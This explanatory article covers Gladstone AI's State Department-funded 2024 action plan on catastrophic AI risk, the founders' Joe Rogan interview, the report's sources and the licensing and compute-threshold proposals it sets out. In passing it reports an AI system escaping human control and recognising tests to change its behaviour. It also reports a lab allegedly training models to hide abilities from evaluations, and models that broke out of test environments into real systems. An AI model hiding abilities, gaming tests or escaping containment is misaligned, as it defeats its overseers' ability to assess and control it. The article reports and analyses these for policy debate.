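# The Gladstone AI founders on Joe Rogan and their State Department-commissioned report on AI risk

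## The Harris brothers, the State Department contract and the interview

Gladstone AI is a small American consulting firm that briefs government officials on artificial intelligence. In March 2024 it published *Defense in Depth*, a State Department-funded action plan on catastrophic risks from AI. The plan called for federal licences to train the most capable AI systems and a ban on the largest training runs. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote it with a third author, explained their concerns for more than two hours that May on The Joe Rogan Experience, which has one of the largest podcast audiences in the world.

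The subject was already in the news. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and six months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Harrises had begun making their case in Washington well before ChatGPT's release.

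### The founders and the firm

Both brothers trained as physicists. Jeremie did academic research in quantum mechanics before going into business, according to his publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*. Their start-up, SharpestMinds, paired would-be data scientists with working engineers as mentors. Students paid nothing until they found a job, then paid a percentage of their first year's salary, according to Altss' *SharpestMinds*. In the winter of 2018, the company went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme that gives young firms money and advice in return for shares. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, ran it at the time. Another company has since bought SharpestMinds.

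Edouard ran the start-up for four years and worked on AI safety research. His faculty biography, preserved in Coursalytics' *Edouard Harris*, mentions collaborations with people at DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian non-profit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI) and a similar centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Jeremie, meanwhile, hosted a podcast on machine learning.

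OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 changed their plans. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code without being trained separately for each task. In an interview for GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that he and his colleagues thought the principle behind GPT-3 could be extended and expected "a radical acceleration in AI capabilities". Conversations with friends at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, also led them to expect this. They left the start-up and from 2021 briefed American officials, from cabinet secretaries to the staff who handle files.

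At the first briefings, officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for handling them, the brothers recalled in Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

The firm has two founding dates because it has two legal entities. HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contracting records, lists a Virginia corporation dating from October 2021 (*Gladstone Ai Usa*) and a Delaware corporation from August 2022 (*Gladstone.Ai*). Both have their headquarters in Alexandria, across the Potomac from Washington. When the Action Plan came out, the firm had four people. Jeremie was chief executive, and Edouard was chief technology officer and the report's lead author.

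Mark Beall, the third author and a co-founder, had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office through which the Pentagon tried to bring AI into the armed forces. He had also worked at Amazon Web Services, the retailer's cloud-computing arm. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* lists both posts. Beall was Gladstone's chief executive while the firm sought and carried out the State Department work, but he had left by the time the report came out to start a political committee on AI safety.

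### From briefing to publication

In late 2021 the founders found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation considered AI risk part of its job. The bureau works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and teams within it share a mandate with other agencies to address risks from emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau. According to Time, it then decided to pay for a study that could help it judge whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

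The bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund published the call for proposals on 26 October 2022. The single award of $250,000 was open to companies, universities and non-profits based in the United States. According to the text in HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), the department wanted a thorough study of how advanced AI could spread and endanger security, above all while the technology is still in research and development. Applicants also had to cover accidental harm, "including misalignment", the field's word for an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers intended. The possibility of AI escaping control was therefore part of the project from the start, but the eventual winners had been briefing the department on the subject before it wrote the call.

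Applications closed on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT appeared. The application dates explain why published accounts differ on when the report was commissioned. Gladstone's own announcement, which beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces in part, puts the commission in October 2022, "a month before ChatGPT was released", while Time and GZERO both put it in November. The department advertised the money in October, and the firm can hardly have won it before the deadline. The record for the Virginia corporation shows a federal award on 11 January 2023 without naming it. This was probably the award for the report, since the authors describe thirteen months of work and delivered the result on 26 February 2024.

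The State Department advertised a cooperative agreement, though most accounts call it a contract. American law reserves procurement contracts for cases where an agency buys something mainly for its own use. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency funds work that serves a public purpose and stays substantially involved while the recipient does it. The distinction makes little difference to the funding, but it means that the department took part in the project as well as paying for it. That involvement is evident in Jeremie Harris's account to GZERO of workshops where weapons specialists from across the government tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

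The Action Plan draws on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and research bodies. The same authors wrote at least one earlier paper for the project, a 2023 survey of AI technologies and research directions, which the Action Plan cites. The State Department received the 247-page document in February 2024. Gladstone published it on 11 March, and Time, which had obtained an advance copy, broke the story the same day.

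### What "commissioned" means

Headlines called the Action Plan "government-commissioned" or "State Dept.-commissioned", which is accurate but easy to misread. The department chose the topic, selected the firm and paid for the work, but it did not adopt the conclusions. The title page of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) has the usual disclaimer for such work, which says that the contents are the authors' responsibility and that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State".

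The State Department did not answer Time's requests for comment, but an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the official said the department constantly assesses how AI fits its goal of protecting American interests. The official also stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson responded to CNN by praising the president's executive order and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

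In June, after the Rogan interview, the department gave its fullest statement, to The Washington Times (2024). It said Gladstone's work "is just one of many sources we and the interagency may reference" in assessing the risks of AI. ("The interagency" means the departments that work on a question together.) It added that people in the AI community differ on the nature and urgency of the risk, and it did not take a side. Yet the article described the Harrises as "U.S. government-backed researchers" who had investigated the labs "in coordination with the State Department". Readers could easily take those phrases as an endorsement, which the department had been careful not to give.

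Jeremie Harris says in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that national-security agencies routinely order outside studies of fast-moving technologies that they lack the staff to understand. He said the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a vested interest in the outcome.

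The department did not respond when Time asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list. Later spending suggests that the office that paid for the study continued to treat AI as part of its job. On 1 April 2024, three weeks after publication, it invited bids for a $2 million project on the physical and computer security of AI research (U.S. Department of State, *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*; listed by HigherGov, 2024). Later that year came a $4 million call about AI systems that design molecules (U.S. Department of State, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*). The bureau has since been reorganised and renamed, but a new round of the molecular programme was taking questions from applicants in June 2026 (U.S. Department of State, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks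 Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, 2026). The office may have found the Gladstone study useful, but the sequence is equally consistent with it having already made up its mind about AI in 2022, when it advertised for the study.

Gladstone has continued to work for the government. In June 2025 the Air Force gave it a three-year contract, with a ceiling just under $5 million, to apply AI to flight testing. HigherGov's *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* lists Gladstone as the only bidder.

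### Terms and argument

The Action Plan raises concerns about both the theft of **model weights** and companies giving them away. A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with a fixed set of other numbers, the weights, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The weights start out random. In training, the computer shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every weight to make that word slightly more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. All the expense of training goes into finding the weights, which are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model and can run it or train it further.

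**Compute** is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in single operations, such as a multiplication or an addition, and training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ of them. **Scaling** means making models more capable by increasing their size, training data and compute together. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as these quantities grow. A company could therefore expect a bigger budget to produce a better model without a new scientific discovery, although it could not predict from this trend which new abilities the model would have. Regulators are also interested in compute because big training runs need many specialised chips, which are physical objects that a government can count and control.

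**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, has no settled meaning, and the definitions in use in March 2024 differed considerably. Time described it as a hypothetical technology that could do most tasks at least as well as a human. Harris and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AGI outperforms humans "across all economic and strategically relevant domains", such as making long-term plans that would work under real-world conditions. They use the term "frontier AI labs" for organisations that build the most advanced general-purpose systems and whose research aims at AGI or could plausibly lead to it, and give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples.

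The report distinguishes two dangers. Weaponization is the risk that people use advanced AI to carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or digital attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. Loss of control, which requires no malicious person, is the risk that a system pursuing the wrong aims becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The authors think either danger could be catastrophic, a term that a footnote defines to include human extinction.

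The report argues that competition makes both dangers worse. The company that reaches AGI first stands to collect most of the economic reward, so every lab has a reason to scale as fast as it can. Safety research and security bring in little revenue directly. The report acknowledges that some labs fund them out of genuine concern, but a lab that spends heavily on either may fall behind one that does not. Weak safety research leaves developers less able to control what they build, while weak security lets a hostile state or criminal group steal a model and turn it into a weapon without training one. The same logic applies to countries, which may race one another to build their own AI. On this account, the outcome could be bad even if nobody in the industry is reckless, and a lab that wanted to slow down could not safely do so alone. The report therefore concludes that the government has to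 step in.

They call their answer "defense in depth", a term from military and nuclear-safety planning for overlapping protections that still work as a whole if any one of them fails. They concede that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and ask subject-matter experts to vet them.

### The interview with Joe Rogan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris were the only guests on episode 2156 of The Joe Rogan Experience, which appeared in May 2024, about two months after the Action Plan. Rogan, a comedian and martial-arts commentator, hosts the show alone, and his unscripted conversations run for hours. He has no technical background in AI and asked questions as a curious layman.

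For more than two hours, the brothers discussed much of their report in everyday language. They talked about why scaling had persuaded them to leave their company, how people might use AI as a weapon, how a system might escape its developers' control, what China might be taking from American labs, and what the government should do. They used "open source" where specialists would usually say "open-weight", meaning a model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Strictly, open-source software includes everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, but most of these models are released without their training data.

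## How the report gathered its evidence, and how far it can be trusted

The argument that competition makes AI companies careless depends on what happens inside those companies, which outsiders seldom see. Harris and colleagues tried to find out by speaking to more than two hundred people over thirteen months. Some of the most alarming passages in the Action Plan come from unnamed lab employees.

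### Who the authors spoke to

The executive summary sorts the two hundred by type: officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power), AI safety organisations, experts in security and computing, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. It gives no number for any group. Egan reported that top AI executives and specialists in weapons of mass destruction were among the two hundred. Many of these people knew something useful about policy or technology, but a Canadian official or a chip engineer does not usually know how a lab in San Francisco tests its models.

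The brothers told Rogan they had spoken to "a couple of dozen" people inside the labs, which would be roughly one in eight of the total. The two figures do not conflict, but news reports used the larger one, and a reader could easily think that two hundred insiders had described their own workplaces.

When GZERO asked how the authors chose their interviewees, Jeremie Harris said that they already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them personally. They tried to cover every important informed view, including that of people who doubt that AI is dangerous. At the labs they met executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the teams that make models more capable. They also visited universities in the United States and Britain, and talked to AI auditing companies and civil-society groups. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people quickly, but the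 sample is not representative because the authors' own contacts shaped it. Those contacts included the friends at OpenAI whose expectations had helped persuade the brothers to change careers.

The brothers told Rogan that State Department staff were present at lab visits and that some of the follow-up conversations took place informally, in bars. An employee has reasons to be guarded in a company meeting room with a government official present. Employees can be franker in a bar, but those who are worried are also more likely to turn up for a second conversation than those who think everything is fine.

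The brothers said on the show that one lab employee had asked them to be "more ambitious". The request is striking because companies usually want regulators to do less. Jeremie Harris made a broader claim to GZERO, that many executives and staff at the labs wanted "a more balanced approach" and that important groups there would welcome safeguards. The employee's remark shows that at least one insider wanted more, but it reached the public through the brothers, whose proposals it favours.

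### What the lab employees told them

On the day the plan came out, Perrigo (2024) published a selection of the anonymous accounts in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One person worried about a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed lab that did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab expected AGI soon but had no adequate means of containing it. Others doubted the labs could keep out a determined thief. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Perrigo's requests for comment.

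The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the few reviewers to go through the plan section by section, discusses another of its stories in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). In this story, a major lab was testing newly improved AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The lab ran them without monitoring or controls, though nobody understood well what they could do. Mowshowitz thought this was a terrible practice and a bad precedent, but that the actual danger at the time was probably minimal.

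Another accusation is about evaluations, the tests that labs run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. A developer who knows the questions beforehand can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, until it gives harmless answers. Teaching a model to hide an ability this way is easier than removing it. According to Perrigo, the report cites an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, who judged that the lab was gaming its tests like this. Outsiders cannot check the accusation without knowing which lab it was. The general warning holds even without the expert's account, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since a prompt that nobody tried might still bring it out.

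Edouard Harris told Perrigo that people working on unreleased systems had compared the situation to Russian roulette. A lab builds a bigger model, nothing terrible happens, and the lab takes this as a reason to build an even bigger one. The comparison explains why a clean record is weak evidence of safety, but it also assumes that building bigger models risks disaster, which the sceptics deny.

Jeremie Harris said many of these employees had considered going public but concluded that they would probably lose their influence over important decisions. Their fear was reasonable, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The authors also withheld the names of the labs, telling The Washington Times that this was to protect their sources. With only a couple of dozen insiders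 involved, naming a lab might well have identified the speaker. Withholding the names also leaves careful labs unable to clear themselves and lets careless ones assume that readers suspect another lab.

### What anonymous testimony can support

No critic quoted here says the authors invented any sources. If they reported honestly, the accounts establish that some people inside frontier labs thought their employers were being reckless. This was worth knowing in March 2024, when the companies' public statements about their own precautions were mostly reassuring. The accounts cannot show how common that opinion was.

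Suppose one lab employee in twenty thinks the company is reckless. A visitor who talks to 24 employees picked at random has a 71 per cent chance of meeting at least one who thinks so (1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71). If half the staff do, the visitor is practically certain to meet one. A visitor is therefore almost as likely to bring back a worried quotation from a lab where alarm is rare as from one where it is widespread. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know how many people the visitor asked and how many of them were not worried.

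The Gladstone interviewees were not a random sample either. Jeremie Harris described the project to Perrigo as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid disaster on their current path. A project with that reputation will attract people with complaints. It may be the best way to hear complaints that companies suppress, but it doesn't reliably measure how many employees share them.

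Mowshowitz made this objection at the time, and his criticism carries particular weight because he already believed most of what the authors were saying. He called the passage on loss of control "anecdata", a joke word for anecdotes treated as data. By his count it quoted three people out of about two hundred, and a sceptic could fairly assume that they were the three most worried. He asked for statistics, such as the percentage of interviewees who thought their lab was unprepared. Comparing three with two hundred is somewhat unfair to the authors, since most of the two hundred did not work at a lab. Three out of the couple of dozen who did would be about one in eight, which sounds much worse. But that fraction is no more informative than his without a tally of what the others said.

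In a thread announcing the plan, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Edouard Harris wrote that the team had started with concerns but "no preconceptions" and "went in looking for reasons to change our minds". He said they found the opposite. The brothers were hardly starting fresh, though, since they had spent more than a year briefing officials on the dangers of AI before the project began. They took some precautions against fooling themselves, above all holding workshops where government weapons specialists attacked their analysis. They also cite two well-known sceptics, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who consider the risk of extinction very low, but their reply there is that other prominent researchers disagree. As Mowshowitz remarks, this leaves the reader with rival authorities and no way to choose between them.

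The public has heard very little from the interviewees who were not worried, so it is hard to judge how serious the search for contrary evidence was. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that labs were increasingly hiring people who cared more about capabilities than about risks, but he gave no figures.

Other researchers have handled similar questions in ways that are easier to check. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)*, which draws on interviews conducted with AI safety experts in almost the same months, reports majority and minority views separately. Many experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the day, while a smaller group thought it would take larger breakthroughs. The interviewer also asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, which helps when everyone in a small field reads the same things.

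Surveys can reach a wider group of people. The research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, so worried people may have been overrepresented here too, but AI Impacts published the response rate, so readers can allow for that.

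A third approach uses almost no testimony. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and on a questionnaire that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the companies did worst on "existential safety", their plans for keeping very capable systems under control. Axios points out that the institute has strong views of its own, but a company that disagrees with its grade can look up the indicator and dispute it, which none of the labs could do with the Gladstone accounts.

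### Citations and probabilities

Much of the Action Plan does not depend on anonymous sources, and its executive summary has numbered references of varying quality. Harris and colleagues support the claim that labs take loss of control seriously by citing two public documents, OpenAI's announcement of a team to work on the problem and Anthropic's safety policy.

The opening claim, that AI is creating risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction, has four references. The first is a mathematical paper showing that, in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power or keeping options open. The second is congressional testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third is a 2022 tweet by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, predicting that malware will become "extremely bad" once people combine it with AI models that write code. The fourth is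 "Deliverable 2", the authors' own 2023 survey for the project. This survey is also the only reference for the warning that adversaries could steal American AI systems and turn them against the United States.

The summary's warning about theft cites the authors' own earlier work, Deliverable 2, as authors often do. The two entries for Deliverable 2 are the only ones in the bibliography without a web address, so readers of the summary have to take the authors' word for the warning. Deliverable 2 may contain good evidence, but citing it shows only that the authors had reached this conclusion before and adds no independent support.

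The plan's authors acknowledge how little is known about the probability of disaster, and describe the timescale and degree of risk as "highly uncertain". They say there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely, according to Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. He covered AI for the financial news site TheStreet and read the whole document. The authors instead rely on theoretical arguments and on experiments with today's weaker systems, an approach they say has "significant limitations".

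They argue for acting anyway as a precaution. If the worst outcome is extreme and irreversible, a government should leave a wide margin of safety even though it cannot calculate the odds. Engineers treat dams and reactors this way. But a margin of safety requires sacrifices, and it is hard to say how large a sacrifice is justified without at least a rough idea of the probability.

Gladstone AI recognised that AI companies "may also face incentives to exaggerate" how close they are to AGI, so it privately questioned a handful of technical people. By Edouard Harris's account, it asked them in December 2023 for the chance of ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and both the report and its publicity included those figures. Harris later disclosed on X that only "5-10" people had taken part. He called the 20 per cent answer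 somewhat anomalous, but said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case".

With so few respondents, that last pattern could easily be chance. Lab employees also usually own shares in their companies, so they have some incentive to exaggerate even in a private poll. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because respondents may well have interpreted it in different ways. The plan describes the question as about "global and irreversible effects", and Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might qualify. If "catastrophic" meant at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, which he gives as Anthropic's definition, he would have put himself at the low end of the range.

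No such catastrophe occurred in 2024, but that does not refute the poll, because even the most pessimistic respondent thought there was an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one that year. If the question was whether the world would be "on a path to" catastrophe, a year without one does not show whether the answers were right.

### Who stood to gain

The brothers told Rogan that they had taken no money from investors or from effective altruist donors. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, and its wealthy supporters have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe. Critics often suspect these donors of buying influence in Washington. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist whom Krietzberg quotes, had told The New Yorker that people who warn of extinction "are all endowed and funded by the tech billionaires", which does not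 match the brothers' account of Gladstone. Mowshowitz, who follows the movement closely, also wrote that effective altruists had not funded the firm and had no links to it.

Gladstone also had more ordinary commercial interests. It earns its money from such reports and briefings, and the Action Plan finds that understanding of AI across the government is "uneven" and recommends more education and training. If officials took the advice, firms like Gladstone could expect more work. This is a reason to check the finding against other sources, but a weak reason to reject it, since most people in March 2024 would have agreed that few officials understood the most advanced AI systems.

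Mark Beall's departure raises a harder question about how far the report can be trusted, because he launched a super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, on 11 March 2024, the day the plan came out. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Beall said the group was, to his knowledge, the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. He founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. Beall told VentureBeat that the group was bipartisan, had secured its first investments and planned to raise millions of dollars for a voter education campaign.

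The VentureBeat reporter found it strange that a political action committee (PAC) launched on the same day as an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris replied that the PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone, which had no say in when it launched. Beall was less careful to separate the two. He praised the plan as a "great service" and added that "now, the real work begins", meaning getting Congress to pass a first law. Gladstone delivered the plan only two weeks before the PAC launched, so Beall was probably preparing the campaign while the plan was in its final stages. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gladstone was a neutral source of analysis. Even earlier, Beall had written on X that the country needed safeguards urgently "before we get an AI 9/11".

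### How reviewers judged it

The reactions on social media were quick and often hostile. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but endorsed a post about the report, under which somebody had written that "you could get more representative data than this with a twitter poll". That was a fair criticism of the survey of five to ten people, but less so of the project as a whole. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found an old post in which Edouard Harris called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". In this thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything else in pursuing it. The post shows that Harris was interested in extreme scenarios before the State Department hired him, but it has no bearing on whether lab employees told him what he says they did.

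Krietzberg's main complaint was that the plan rested on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts thought might never exist. He also objected that the authors said little about harm AI was already doing. In support he quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, who had said the year before that there is "no science" in the idea of extinction from AI. That remark was about extinction from AI in general, not the plan.

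The most detailed assessment in his article came from David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Bader saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also "a lot of real-world threats". He liked the proposal to protect the AI supply chain and thought the five groups of recommendations contained good ideas for law and policy. He doubted that any government could really control the technology, wanted more attention to bias and deepfakes, and thought AGI was still "a long way off". His doubt about AGI now looks weaker than his other points. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The proof does not make the model AGI by the plan's strict definition, or show that people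 will lose control of such a system. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the plan as fantasy because it anticipates very capable AI.

Others were more positive. Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found it "heartening" that people at the highest levels were taking the subject seriously. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for their use of training data, called the report "extremely important" for urging the government to act fast.

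Mowshowitz's review is the most useful of them because he separated his beliefs from the quality of the evidence. He thought that the picture of the labs was broadly right and that the logical arguments were better than most. He also thought that a government-commissioned report might give people new to the subject permission to take it seriously. But he judged the report a failure at persuading informed sceptics, since anyone following the debate already knew that a determined interviewer could find alarming quotations. He also noted that the authors had not answered what he regards as the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments tend to regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. One of the plan's authors replied under the review, correcting Mowshowitz on the thresholds for computing power but otherwise calling the review a "good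 and accurate job" of summarising the document and welcoming its criticism. He did not contest the point about the interviews.

### What lab employees have said publicly since

The brothers had better witnesses by the time they spoke to Rogan. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had both resigned in mid-May 2024, and the brothers discussed their departures on the show. Sutskever and Leike had led the team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and the Action Plan cites their announcement of the team. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured.

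Leike's complaint closely resembles the anonymous one about a lab too eager to build the next system. It is much stronger evidence, because Leike was senior and made it under his own name about a company that could respond. It was also narrower, since he joined Anthropic within two weeks and so evidently did not think every frontier lab was hopeless.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about the risks of AI. They wrote that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns. They asked for an end to bans on criticism, for anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and for protection from retaliation. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously, which supports Jeremie Harris's explanation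 of why his sources would not give their names.

More testimony followed in July, when an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned a product's launch party before it knew whether the product was safe. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* quotes the employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." In January 2025 the safety researcher Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race to AGI a risky gamble. By then, Fortune (2025) was describing an "exodus" of safety researchers from the company.

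All this makes it very likely that the Gladstone accounts described something real at OpenAI. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, because few people from those companies had spoken out by then. Some of the public critics may also be among the anonymous ones, so the two groups can't simply be added together. On the other side, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. They had various motives, including a pending sale of employee shares, and the letter was not about safety. Still, most of the staff evidently preferred Altman to a board that had lost confidence in him, at about the time the Harrises were hearing from those who were troubled.

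Public evidence now covers more than one company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). Both paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. These were different models from those of 2024, but this was the kind of failure the interviewees had feared when they spoke of weak containment. In September Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, wrote that both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the industry of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in several states, Axios reported. OpenAI said that it was working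 on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

The Action Plan gives no count of worried employees. According to Fortune, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, made a related demand in July 2026 by signing a letter that called for ways to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The signers are still a minority of the many thousands who work at these companies. They had also seen two more years of rapid progress, so their letter cannot show what the typical lab employee thought when the Harrises did their interviews.

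## The proposal to license AI training and ban the largest runs

The Action Plan proposed a way to slow AI development more than two years before those 1,300 lab employees asked for one. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but a law would bind every company. The Action Plan therefore called on Congress to create an agency that would license the training of powerful models and ban the largest training runs.

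### The five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues sort their recommendations into five "lines of effort", a military planner's term for groups of tasks that serve one goal.

Line 1 consists of interim safeguards that the president and federal departments could introduce within one to three years, without waiting for Congress. An "AI Observatory" would keep the government informed about the most advanced AI work. Developers would have to follow an initial set of safety and security rules, overseen by a task force from several departments. The government would also control the supply of advanced chips and other inputs to AI development. The report lists four existing laws that might give the president the necessary authority, including the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. According to Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone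 Report*, the report concedes that these laws might not apply. The fallback is to ask the labs and cloud providers to comply voluntarily, but Mowshowitz expected both to refuse without much stronger evidence of danger.

Line 2 would prepare officials for an emergency. Departments would form working groups, train their staff and agree on warning signs of an AI incident, similar to the signs intelligence agencies watch for that an army is about to move. They would also write contingency plans for particular scenarios.

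Under Line 3, the government would fund safety research, especially on methods of controlling AI that would still work on AGI, and the writing of technical standards. Some of this research needs access to companies' private models, which the government could help arrange, and some would have to be secret. Gladstone warns against relying too heavily on tests, because a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

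The report's fourth line of effort would create the new agency and set the rules on liability. It would need legislation, and Gladstone expected it to take four years or more.

Line 5 extends the same rules abroad. The report recommends a treaty, an International AI Agency to check that countries obey it, and an arrangement among allies to control the supply of chips. Cloud providers would report what their customers do, and the chips would help governments track large training runs. The report rejects closer monitoring because it would give other countries a strong reason to build their own supply chains. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign a treaty that left America and its allies in control of the chips. He found no plan for meeting China's needs within such a system or for coping with China if it stayed out.

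The authors call the details "semi-flexible" and say that existing offices could do some of the new bodies' work. Most of the arguments were about line 4, and few people objected to an observatory or to better training for officials.

### Licences, bans and penalties

The report proposes a Frontier AI Systems Administration, or FAISA, with the power to make rules and issue licences. A company would need the agency's permission to train or release a model above a certain amount of training compute. Training above a second, higher limit would be a crime. Time reported that the agency could raise the upper limit once developers had given enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, and could lower it if existing models proved to have dangerous abilities. According to the report, the ban might "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers" and also slow the chip industry's work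 on faster hardware.

Compute is a convenient trigger for a legal duty because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But compute is only an indirect measure of those abilities, and a clever design may need less of it. The report's example scheme therefore also moves a model up to a stricter tier if it scores 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, however little compute went into it. Only developers already above the lowest threshold would have to give their models the exam.

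The executive summary contains no thresholds. The full document, which Gladstone gave to people who asked for it, includes an example with four tiers. Tier 1 is everything below the lowest threshold. Mowshowitz published those thresholds and suggested higher ones.

| Tier | Starts at, in the plan's example | Starts at, in Mowshowitz's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2: first obligations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ |
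| 3: strict controls on training and security | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4: forbidden | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ operations, would fall into Tier 2. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would be a little under halfway through Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but Mowshowitz uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, which puts it in the forbidden tier along with Google's Gemini Ultra. Time instead described the example limit as just above GPT-4 and Gemini. The two accounts differ by a factor of about two, which is small for an estimate of this kind. Either way, a company that wanted to train a clearly bigger model than those on sale in March 2024 would have had to wait for the agency to raise the limit.

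Mowshowitz thought a system of tiers was the only sane way to regulate, but that the report set its thresholds far too low. He argued that a ban starting below GPT-4 would either force companies to withdraw products that millions of people used or give their owners a permanent monopoly.

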